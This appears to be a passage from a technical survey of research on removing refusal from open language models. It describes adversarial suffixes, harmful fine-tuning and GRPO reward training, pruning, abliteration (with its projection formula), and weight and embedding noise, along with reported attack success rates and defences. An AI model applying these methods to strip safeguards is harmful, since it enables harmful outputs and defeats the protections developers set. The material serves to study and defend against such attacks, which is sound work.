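Each search ran for 200 steps on Llama 2 7B to find one suffix for many requests. The researchers have published conflicting accounts of which objective works better. In the abstract of the workshop version, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, they report that suppressing refusal at one place works better and conclude that refusal has a specific location in the model. In the July 2026 version, they report that suppressing it everywhere works better and conclude that refusal is distributed.

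*Improving GCG* (Kehe, Cakar and Guan, 2025), a course report on the same project, contains the numbers behind the earlier claim. The table compares its results with those of July 2026, showing the share of answers without a refusal phrase and the share that the HarmBench judge classified as harmful.

| Method | No refusal phrase, 2025 | Harmful, 2025 | No refusal phrase, 2026 | Harmful, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
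| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 39% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 1% | 76% | 0% |
| Suppress at one layer and position | 82% | 6% | 84% | 4% |
| Suppress at one layer, all positions | 71% | 0% | 81% | 1% |
| Suppress at all layers, one position | 74% | 1% | 76% | 0% |
| Suppress everywhere | 75% | 0% | 91% | 1% |
| Delete the direction, no suffix | 98% | 56% | 98% | 62% |

The reversal depends on the measure. In 2026, suppressing refusal everywhere did better when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, and also when a Llama Guard judge scored the answers (9% against 6%). Suppressing it at one place still did better on the HarmBench judge. The absence of refusal phrases is a poor measure here, because 39% of answers contained none even without an attack, and the HarmBench judge classified none of those answers as harmful.

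The differences on the HarmBench judge are also small. Deleting the refusal direction involves no search for a suffix, yet its HarmBench result changed by 6 points between the two versions, more than the gap between the two objectives in 2026. The researchers also changed the training requests for the activation objectives, and each result comes from a single suffix. These experiments can't show whether refusal has one location or many. Cakar and colleagues note that the broader objective might do better only because it gives the search more information.

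The experiment provides mixed evidence that suffixes can work by lowering the refusal signal. Lowering it did reduce refusals, but the suffixes produced almost no harmful answers, while deleting the direction produced them for more than half of the requests. The suffixes may not have suppressed the signal enough, or they may have disrupted the model in other ways. The 2025 report contains some evidence of disruption. Adding a suffix left the activations further from those with the direction deleted than they were on the plain requests, so the suffixes were making large changes that deletion doesn't make. Ordinary GCG also barely worked in 200 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about how GCG's successful suffixes work.

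As with attacks on the embeddings, much of the shortfall may come from having to use real tokens. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) looked for suffixes that would move a model's activations to a chosen target, with the harmless goal of making it answer in German. Replacing the 20 suffix tokens with 20 free vectors raised success well above what tokens achieved, to 97% of 30 prompts on Gemma 2 2B and 93% on Qwen 3 1.7B. Pushing activations too far can stop the model from answering. Aiming for twice the change reduced the success rate on Qwen to 70%, mostly because the model gave empty answers.

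### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it could represent either the model's decision to refuse or its recognition that the request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that these are different signals by comparing activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer.

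Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't separate the signals for harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore used harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the message, the accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, and the refused harmless requests resembled other harmless ones. At the end of the template, each group resembled other requests that got the same response. The results were the same in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B.

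When Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens that follow the user's message, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% on Llama 3, from 98% to 81% on Qwen 2 and from 100% to 85% on Llama 2. This fits the hijacking results, since a suffix that controls those tokens would control the positions where much of the refusal signal forms.

The difference in means at the end of the message gives a harmfulness direction, whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 on Llama 2. Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues couldn't tell from refusals alone what each one represents. They instead asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction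 generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mainly makes the model more likely to produce words of refusal.

Because the refusal and harmfulness signals are separate, researchers can test which of them a jailbreak changes. GCG suffixes and handwritten templates generally lowered the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewrites sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal. A classifier that used only the harmfulness signal recognised 91% to 100% of successful suffix attacks as harmful, depending on the model, but only 42% to 75% of successful persuasion attacks. The suffix result is informative only if the classifier reads a position after the suffix, because a suffix can't affect the activations at earlier tokens.

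The separation may also resolve a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues noticed. Their suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while earlier researchers had found that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if a suffix leaves the model's recognition of harm largely intact but blocks its effect on the answer.

### Different attacks leave different traces

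In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals during three kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B and found similar patterns on Qwen 2.5 7B. Besides PAIR, they tested DAN, a handwritten prompt that gives the model an unrestricted persona, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code. The table shows the signals at layer 27, before the model starts to answer.

| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
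|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | active | active |
| DAN | active | suppressed |
| PAIR | suppressed | active |
| CodeAttack | suppressed | suppressed |
| Harmless request | inactive | inactive |

PAIR is the hardest attack to reconcile with the idea that refusal depends on a single direction, because the model answered even though its refusal signal was active. The paper's list of contributions states that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but its measurements for PAIR contradict this. The harmfulness signal may have been low simply because PAIR's attacker model can soften the request.

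These results come from measurements without interventions, so they don't show that each pattern caused the model to comply. The two directions are also hard to tell apart around layer 12, where they are most alike, and they separate clearly only in later layers. The answer might be determined before then, in which case a signal at layer 27 could be active without affecting it.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a vector from the activations of one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other, very different classes less effective. They suggest that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism. Their suggestion doesn't necessarily conflict with the patterns in *HARC*, because attacks that begin by disrupting different signals may still affect a common later step. But the vector could also work by strengthening refusal in general,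 which would weaken many attacks even if they had no mechanism in common.

Chua and colleagues left GCG out because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it, so there is no direct comparison with the other three attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' results, successful suffixes lowered the refusal signal and often left the harmfulness signal high, which made them more like DAN than PAIR. A gibberish suffix and a role-play story could therefore have a similar effect inside the model.

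Chua and colleagues also tracked the signals while the model was answering. With DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong again as the harmful answer appeared, and with CodeAttack they became moderately active. The model seems to detect that its own text is harmful, even when it didn't detect harm in the prompt, but it keeps writing. The size of this effect is uncertain because each attack was measured at the token where its signal peaked. Chua and colleagues think the signals return too late, after the prompt has committed the model to complying.

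## How much must the weights change before refusal disappears?

A suffix doesn't change the weights and has to act through attention. An attacker who can edit the weights has more freedom, and a very small edit is enough to remove refusal if it goes in the right direction. The usual measure of an edit's size is the length of $\Delta$, the list of differences between the new weights and the old. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. An aligned model can keep refusing after random noise is added to its weights, even when the noise is thousands of times larger by this measure than the change made by a short fine-tuning run on harmful examples.

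### Fine-tuning on example answers

The simplest fine-tuning attack trains the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, adjusting the weights to make those answers more likely. It lowers the same loss as GCG, but the target is the whole answer rather than its opening, and the attack changes the weights rather than the prompt. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two open chat models on small sets of harmful examples, then tested them on 520 harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers without a refusal phrase.

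| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The first ten harmful examples caused most of the increase in the rate of harmful responses. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 examples of safe behaviour with the 100 harmful ones, the rate stayed close to zero.

The attack also works through a fine-tuning service. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) used ten harmful examples to raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Also in 2023, Zhan and colleagues used 340 examples to remove GPT-4's protections, reporting a 95% success rate.

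Harmless data can weaken refusal too. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites another of Qi and colleagues' results, in which one pass through Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. But the effect depends on the data. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples of an ordinary task, after which only 2.4% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. The figure was 16.4% when harmful examples made up 5% of the data, and 46.8% when they made up 20%.

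Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal more when the data is further from what the model saw in earlier training. They moved the weights of Qwen 2.5 7B in a straight line towards several fine-tuned versions, and beyond them. Refusal withstood about as large a change towards the developer's own long-context version as it did under random noise, but it disappeared after a smaller change towards a version fine-tuned on Alpaca. Two datasets are too few to establish the rule, but the results show that weight changes of the same size can have different effects on refusal.

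### Rewarding compliance

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model writes its own answers, a judge scores how fully each one meets the harmful request, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Geisler and colleagues gave their suffix search almost the same objective, but they varied the prompt and kept the weights fixed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmRLVR*, optimised it over the weights with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that developers use to train models to reason. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

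$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The algorithm makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. It can therefore reinforce an answer that refuses less firmly than the others, even if none of them fully complies.

HarmRLVR trained five open models on 64 harmful prompts without example answers and reached an average success rate of 96%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, with answers from a model that had no safeguards, averaged 85%. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the highest harmfulness score. The supervised models often kept disclaimers in their harmful answers, so part of the gap may reflect tone. One of the five models had no dedicated safety training and complied with 29% of requests before this training.

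The reward-trained models also performed better on ordinary tasks. On Llama 3 8B, average accuracy on classification and mathematics tests rose from 78% to 81% after HarmRLVR and fell to 66% after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate another model's wording, whereas reward training selects among answers the model could already write. Consistent with this, HarmRLVR changed the output probabilities less, with a KL divergence from the original model on harmful requests of 0.03, compared with 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning.

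Liu and colleagues then tried to restore refusal by rewarding it on the same prompts. This worked on the model without safety training, where the attack success rate fell from 29% to 0.4%. On the attacked Llama 3, the rate fell only from 96.9% to 96.5%, and the model's general helpfulness score dropped from 7.7 to 2.7 out of 10. They conclude that alignment is easier to break than to restore, though they tried this on only one attacked model.

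*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) also uses GRPO, with even less data. It reports that training on a single prompt, with no answer provided, is enough to remove refusal from a range of open models, including for kinds of harm that the prompt doesn't mention. A single prompt can hardly teach a model how to answer so many different requests, so the model must already have had the ability, and training must have changed something that many kinds of refusal depend on.

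### Deleting weights and directions

An attacker can also remove refusal by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores each weight's importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary answers. Pruning the weights that matter for refusals but not for ordinary answers, about 3% of the total, largely removed refusal and left most of the model's usefulness intact.

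The same work describes a low-rank version of the experiment. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and produces one direction in the output. Removing about 2.5% of these pieces had a similar effect on refusal. But freezing the safety-critical weights didn't protect the model, because fine-tuning could still remove refusal by changing other weights.

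Pruning has also worked on newer models. NeuroStrike, a 2026 attack by Wu and colleagues, finds neurons that are active in refusals and switches them off. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison on Llama 3.1 8B using 100 harmful requests, with 20 tries at each. NeuroStrike raised the share of requests that the model answered unsafely at least once from 8% to 87%.

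Abliteration is an even simpler low-rank edit. With the refusal direction written as a column vector $r$ of length 1, each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream becomes

$$W' = (I - rr^\top)W$$

Suppose the matrix receives an input $a$ and would normally write $o = Wa$. After the edit it writes

$$W'a = Wa - r\,(r^\top Wa) = o - r\,(r^\top o)$$

The number $r^\top o$ is the component of the output along $r$, so the edit subtracts exactly that component. To check that nothing along $r$ is left, multiply by $r^\top$. Since $r^\top r = 1$,

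$$r^\top W'a = r^\top o - (r^\top r)(r^\top o) = 0$$

This holds for every input $a$, so no prompt can make the matrix write along $r$. The rest of the output is unchanged, because any direction $v$ at right angles to $r$ has $v^\top r = 0$, and so $v^\top W'a = v^\top o$. For example, if $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the original matrix writes $(5, 0)$, the component along $r$ is 3. Subtracting $3r = (1.8, 2.4)$ leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$, whose component along $r$ is $1.92 - 1.92 = 0$.

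The edit is small compared with the matrix. The residual stream of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions. If a matrix writes about equally strongly in all of them, removing one direction takes away 1/4,096 of its squared Frobenius norm, so the norm of the change is $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 1.6%, of the matrix's norm. The true figure depends on how strongly each matrix writes along the removed direction $r$.

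### The safety basin

Fine-tuning, pruning and abliteration all choose their changes for their effect. To find out what an arbitrary change does, Peng and colleagues added random noise to the weights of four chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They drew a random direction $d$, rescaled it in each layer $i$ to the length of that layer's weights, and measured the attack success rate $S$ at different distances $\alpha$ along it:

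$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta_0 + \alpha \hat d), \qquad \hat d_i = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_{0,i}\rVert$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the noise in each layer has a tenth of the norm of that layer's weights. This rescaling makes models with different weight sizes comparable. At each of 20 steps along the direction, the model responded to 80 harmful requests, and any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success.

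The success rate stayed near the original model's over a wide range around $\alpha = 0$, then rose abruptly, almost as a step function. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the safety basin. All four models had one, and the basin also appeared with a second set of requests and with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter version.

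Beyond the basin, a high success rate can mean that the model complies with harmful requests or that it produces gibberish, which counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. In one set of sample answers from Llama 2, the model refused a harmful request at $\alpha = 0.25$, complied fluently at $\alpha = -0.25$, and produced gibberish at $\pm 0.5$. In measurements on ordinary prompts, it stayed fluent up to about 0.4. Some amounts of noise therefore remove refusal but leave the language coherent, though where this range lies depends on the direction of the noise.

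Peng and colleagues summarise a basin in a score called VISAGE, the average safety margin over random perturbations with $\alpha$ between −0.5 and 0.5, excluding points where safety has failed completely. They propose using it to predict how well a model will withstand fine-tuning. Llama 2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73, and Vicuna did comply more often after fine-tuning. But the prediction was tested on only these two models, and they differed by just 1.3 points after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Another table in the same paper also gives Vicuna's score as 77.

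Adding noise to the weights can stop an optimised prompt from working even when it leaves refusal intact. Peng and colleagues tried published jailbreaks, made with GCG and PAIR, on copies of the target models with noise added to the weights. In some directions, small amounts of noise sharply reduced the success rate. The Llama 2 test used only six prompts, four of which worked on the original weights, but Vicuna showed the same sensitivity. A developer could therefore add a little noise to the weights before each answer as a defence, although an attacker could respond by optimising the prompt against several noisy copies.

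### Do other abilities have basins too?

Peng and colleagues contrast the safety basin with the model's other abilities, which they say peak at the original weights and decline gradually as the weights change. However, when they tested Llama 2 on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the algebra score peaked at $\alpha = 0.2$, and the foreign-policy score was slightly higher at $\alpha = 0.15$ than at the original weights ($\alpha = 0$).

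Chen and colleagues dispute this contrast between refusal and other abilities. They argue that other abilities decline gradually only when the score is based on the probabilities that the model assigns to answers, and that they also form basins when the model writes an answer and a judge marks it right or wrong. They added noise with the same standard deviation to every weight of Qwen 2.5 7B. The refusal rate stayed at 100% up to a standard deviation of 0.001, and the scores for mathematics and general knowledge stayed the same up to 0.0015. The coding score fell from 88% to 74% at 0.004 and to 11% at 0.0055.

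Part of the flatness comes from the scoring, since a small change in probabilities has no effect until a different token becomes the most likely one. Chen and colleagues think the scoring doesn't fully explain it, because the wording of the answers often changed inside the basin while the answers stayed correct.

The safety basin was as wide as the basin for general ability in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but it was much narrower in a Mistral model. Random noise is therefore a poor attack on models like Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 7B, because noise strong enough to break refusal is also close to breaking the rest of the model. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had no clear basin, while the one with 32 billion had a basin nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's.

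### Why random noise misses the harmful directions

Geometry explains much of the difference between random and chosen changes. Let $v$ be a fixed direction that weakens refusal and $u$ a random direction, both of length 1, in a space with $n$ dimensions. Turn the axes so that $v$ lies along the first one. The component of $u$ along $v$ is then just its first coordinate. The squares of all $n$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/n$:

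$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot v)^2\big] = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{typical size of } u\cdot v = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

For a model with 7 billion weights, $1/\sqrt{7\times10^9}$ is about 0.000012. A random step therefore goes almost entirely in directions other than $v$.

Chen and colleagues measured the length of several weight changes in Qwen 2.5 7B, each relative to the chat model's weights. The table gives their results.

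| Change | Length |
|---|---|
| Random noise under which at least 90% of harmful requests still fail | 251 |
| To the developer's long-context version | 152 |
| Back to the base model, before chat training | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, two settings | 3.1 and 0.25 |
| Brief fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.071 |

The noise is about 3,500 times longer than the weight change from the harmful fine-tuning. But its typical component along any one direction, including the direction of the fine-tuning, is $251 \times 0.000012$, or about 0.003. The fine-tuning moved the weights 24 times further than that in its own direction. The paper doesn't report whether this fine-tuning run removed refusal, but it shows that moving the weights along a direction obtained from harmful examples quickly destroyed refusal and left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact.

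The base model has had no chat or safety training, yet its distance from the chat model is only a tenth of the size of the tolerated noise. Chen and colleagues describe fine-tuned models within a distance of 251 as lying inside the basin, and take this to support the view that benign fine-tuning inside it preserves the model's abilities. By that standard the base model is inside the basin too, so a radius measured with random noise can't show that a model at the same distance in a chosen direction is safe.

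Peng and colleagues use "basin" differently when they write that harmful fine-tuning drags a model out of the basin. They plotted the landscape on a plane through the original model and two fine-tuned ones, and the model fine-tuned only on harmful data lay in the unsafe part of it. Both descriptions can be true if the safe region is extremely wide in most directions and very narrow in a few.

The calculation rests on three assumptions:

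- **Few directions weaken refusal.** If there are $k$ of them at right angles to one another, the typical component in the space they span is $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 1,000 such directions, noise of length 251 would move the model by about 0.095 within that space, further than the harmful fine-tuning did, although many of the individual movements would go the wrong way and strengthen refusal.
- **The effect of a step is roughly proportional to its component along $v$.** For longer steps, the curvature of the landscape adds small effects from all 7 billion dimensions, and these grow with the square of the noise. The calculation therefore explains why noise is weak but can't predict where the basin ends.
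- **The noise has no preferred direction.** Peng and colleagues' rescaling puts more noise into layers with larger weights, so 0.000012 is only a guide for their experiments.

Yang and colleagues looked for directions in which a small change to the weights removes refusal. They defined the alignment direction as the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's, and compared it with the direction of fine-tuning on harmful data. In Llama 2 7B, refusal persisted after long steps along the alignment direction but disappeared after much shorter ones along the harmful direction.

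They conclude more broadly that any movement at right angles to the alignment direction quickly destroys safety. That can't be right as stated, because a random step is almost entirely at right angles to that direction, and models tolerate random steps. They also report that the harmful direction is closer to a right angle than chance would predict, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But 0.0085 is about 700 times larger than expected for random directions in 7 billion dimensions. It would fit vectors with roughly ten thousand entries, so the comparison probably used small pieces of the weights, and its meaning for the whole model is unclear.

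The finding still led to a defence, in which Yang and colleagues penalised movement away from the alignment direction during fine-tuning. Across datasets with up to 20% harmful examples, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 4.1%, with no loss of accuracy on the intended task.

### A guarantee for very small changes

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage that any change of a given length can do, even one that an attacker chooses. Let $S(\theta)$ now be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and $\bar S(\theta)$ its average when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every weight. A known result called randomised smoothing gives

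$$\bar S(\theta_0+\Delta) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(\theta_0)\big) - \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a position on the standard bell curve into the probability of falling below it. The intuition is that averaging over noise smooths out cliffs. Two clouds of noise whose centres are close together, relative to their spread, consist mostly of the same models, so their average refusal rates can't differ much.

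For Qwen 2.5 7B, $\sigma$ is 0.003 and the noisy model refuses at least 90% of requests. (An appendix gives $\sigma$ as 0.03, but 0.003 matches a noise length of 251.) Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, a weight change of length 0.001 leaves a guaranteed refusal rate of 83%. The guarantee falls to 50% at 0.0038 and to 2% at 0.01, which Chen and colleagues give as the edge of the guaranteed region. The harmful fine-tuning run, at 0.071, is far outside that region. To guarantee even 50% refusal at that distance, the model would have to keep refusing at the same rate under noise about 18 times stronger.

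The guarantee also applies only to the noisy model, so it no longer holds if someone fine-tunes open weights and runs the result without adding noise. It would be more useful to a company that controls how its fine-tuned models run and could add the noise itself.

Training can widen a basin. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with noise added to its weights. Afterwards, the model tolerated more noise and forgot less of its original training when fine-tuned. They measured this on ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show that a wider basin would protect refusal from an attacker.

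### The landscape around an attacked model

Liu and colleagues plotted the safety landscape around one model before and after two attacks. The original model had a large safe region. Supervised fine-tuning on harmful data shrank it, and HarmRLVR's reward training nearly eliminated it. They offer this as one reason why reward training is the more effective attack.

The flattened basin may instead be a result of the attack's success. Each landscape shows what happens when random noise is added to a model's weights. This noise has almost no component along the direction in which the attack moved the weights, so it rarely reverses the attack. A thoroughly attacked model should therefore look unsafe everywhere nearby, while a partly attacked one should keep some safe areas. The landscapes do suggest that adding random noise won't restore refusal after HarmRLVR.

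### Random noise in the prompt

Random noise is much more effective when added to the prompt's embeddings. Dubey and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embedding of every prompt token and left the weights unchanged. If the model's answer was safe or meaningless, they drew new noise and tried again. This eventually produced an unsafe answer to each of the 100 requests on all six open models tested. The first column of results shows how many requests got at least one unsafe answer in 20 tries without noise.

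| Model | Broken without noise | Average tries until first success, with noise | Length of noise relative to the prompt's embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 1.8 | 206% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13% | 9.0 | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 1.7 | 39% |
| GLM-4 9B | 56% | 1.4 | 220% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97% | 1.7 | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 1.6 | 240% |

These results don't contradict the safety basin, because the studies measure success differently. Peng and colleagues took one answer per request at each noise level and averaged over the requests. Dubey and colleagues counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded, which gives a much higher success rate for the same attack.

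Repetition can't fully explain the result, because on five of the six models the first success came after fewer than two attempts on average. SmolLM3 and Mistral rarely refused to begin with, but Llama 3.1 did refuse, and noise overcame its refusals just as quickly.

The amount of noise probably matters more. For each model, Dubey and colleagues chose the noise level that gave the most unsafe answers in a trial on a few requests. As the noise increased, the share of unsafe answers rose to a peak and then fell, and more of the answers became meaningless. Peng and colleagues saw a similar sequence when they added noise to the weights of Llama 2, which refused under little noise, could comply under more and finally produced gibberish. The embedding attack uses the middle range of noise, whereas the basin is the range below it. The relative lengths in the table are hard to compare with noise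 in the weights, because Dubey and colleagues averaged the embeddings over the whole context window, including the padding.

The number of dimensions may also contribute. A 30-token request to Llama 3.1 8B has about 123,000 embedding coordinates, so a random direction has a typical component of 0.003 along any fixed direction, about 240 times more than in the weights. Noise of a given length would therefore have a much larger component along a direction that weakens refusal if it were added to the embeddings rather than the weights. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the difference.

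Noise in the embeddings alters the request itself, whereas the random suffixes in Arditi and colleagues' experiment left the request unchanged and the refusal signal strong. The noise may stop the model from recognising the request as harmful while preserving enough of its meaning for the model to answer. Dubey and colleagues didn't measure the refusal signal, so their experiment can't show whether this happens.

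## Can a prompt be written as a change of weights?

Changing the input of a single layer and changing its weights can have exactly the same effect on its output. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends this equivalence to transformers, so that any prompt corresponds to some change of weights. However, the change differs for every token, which limits what the result can show about attacks.

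### One linear layer

The simplest layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If the input changes by $d$, the output becomes $W(x+d) = Wx + Wd$. If the weights change by $D$ instead, the output becomes $(W+D)x = Wx + Dx$. The outputs are equal when $Dx = Wd$, and one matrix that satisfies this is

$$D = \frac{(Wd)\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $x$ gives $Wd$, because $x^\top x = \lVert x\rVert^2$. The matrix has rank one, so its output depends only on the input's component along $x$ and is always a multiple of $Wd$.

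Many other matrices satisfy $Dx = Wd$, but this rank-one matrix has the smallest Frobenius norm. The length of $Dx$ can't exceed the Frobenius norm of $D$ times the length of $x$, so every solution has a norm of at least $\lVert Wd\rVert / \lVert x\rVert$, which is the norm of the rank-one matrix.

Imitating a weight change $D$ through the input is harder. The attacker needs an input change $d$ with $Wd = Dx$, which exists only if $W$ can produce the output $Dx$. The required $d$ also depends on $x$, so the same weight change generally requires a different input change for each input.

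In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) use the same comparison to link two training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low under the worst small change to its weights, and adversarial training does the same for the worst small change to its input. They compare $Wd$ with $Dx$ and suggest that a network that tolerates small changes to $W$ should also tolerate small changes to $x$. They present this as an intuition and don't derive it.

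For one layer and one input, tolerance to weight changes does imply tolerance to input changes. Suppose the network tolerates every change to the layer's weights $W$ with a norm of up to $\rho$. Rank-one changes within that limit can shift the layer's output by up to $\rho\lVert x\rVert$ in any direction, where $x$ is the layer's input. The network must therefore also tolerate any input change $d$ with $\lVert Wd\rVert \le \rho\lVert x\rVert$, since it shifts the output by no more than that. But sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) only lowers an average loss and doesn't guarantee this tolerance. In a deep network, a change to the input also passes through earlier layers, which may amplify it.

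Zhang and colleagues' theorems cover only a linear classifier on artificial data, with one reliable feature and many weak ones that an attacker can easily reverse. Adversarial training and SAM both make the classifier rely more on the reliable feature, but by very different amounts. If $\eta$ is the strength of the weak features and $\epsilon$ the size of the perturbation, adversarial training multiplies the reliable feature's relative weight by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$, and SAM multiplies it by about $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, SAM increases it by only 0.7%, which adversarial training achieves with an input perturbation of $\eta/151$. They acknowledge that the analysis doesn't carry over directly to networks with several layers, but they also found that SAM alone made real classifiers more resistant to input attacks.

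### From one layer to a transformer block

In a transformer block, only attention carries information between positions, so a prompt can affect a later token's MLP only by changing the vector that attention passes to it. Let $a$ be that vector without the context and $a + d$ the vector with it. If $W$ is the first weight matrix of the MLP, the context changes that matrix's input by $d$, and the identity for a single layer gives

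$$\Delta W = \frac{(Wd)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}, \qquad (W+\Delta W)\,a = W(a+d)$$

This is the implicit weight update. The rest of the MLP receives the same numbers either way, so its output is the same. The context can be all or any part of the prompt. For an adversarial suffix, $a$ could be the vector at the last template token when the prompt contains only the request, and $a+d$ the vector at that token when the suffix is added.

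The proof requires $a$ to be nonzero but assumes nothing about how attention works. Dherin and colleagues note that the result also holds if a recurrent network replaces the attention layer. Running the model with the context gives the same output as running it without the context after a weight update, but the model doesn't actually update its weights as it reads a prompt. Calculating $d$ requires running the model both with and without the context.

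Real blocks also have skip connections, which carry the residual stream past the MLP and add it to the MLP's output. If $a$ now includes the stream, and $b$ and $b'$ are the MLP's biases, a simplified block computes

$$a + W'\sigma(Wa+b) + b'$$

where $W'$ is the last weight matrix and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Updating $W$ corrects the MLP's contribution, but the term $a$ at the front still lacks the shift $d$. The equivalence therefore needs an extra vector, $\Delta b' = d$, added to the final bias. With both updates, the block's output is the same as with the context.

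The next block then starts from the correct vector, so the calculation can be repeated block by block through the model. In a 10-layer transformer that Dherin and colleagues trained on linear regression, the outputs of the two versions agreed to about one part in a million. An earlier formula for skip connections had left part of the residual stream out of the MLP's input. Innocenti and Achour (2025) corrected it in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every token position and to the usual placement of normalisation layers, and checked it on similar regression tasks.

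### A worked example

Let the first MLP matrix, the vector without context and the shift caused by the context be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

With the context, the matrix receives $a + d = (1,1)$ and outputs $(2+1,\; 0+3) = (3,3)$. To get the same result without the context, first calculate $Wd = (1,3)$. Since $a$ has length 1, the update is

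$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W+\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by $a = (1,0)$ picks out its first column, which is $(3,3)$.

Suppose that another token has $a = (0,1)$. The update multiplied by this vector is $(0,0)$, so the layer outputs $(1,3)$, as it did before. The update also has no effect on any other vector at right angles to the original $a$. If the context also affects this token, the token needs its own update.

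The extra vector for skip connections is a bias, so it applies to every token. Leaving $\Delta b' = (0,1)$ in place would shift the output for the second token too, whether or not the context would have shifted it.

### Modern architectures and the tests on Gemma 3

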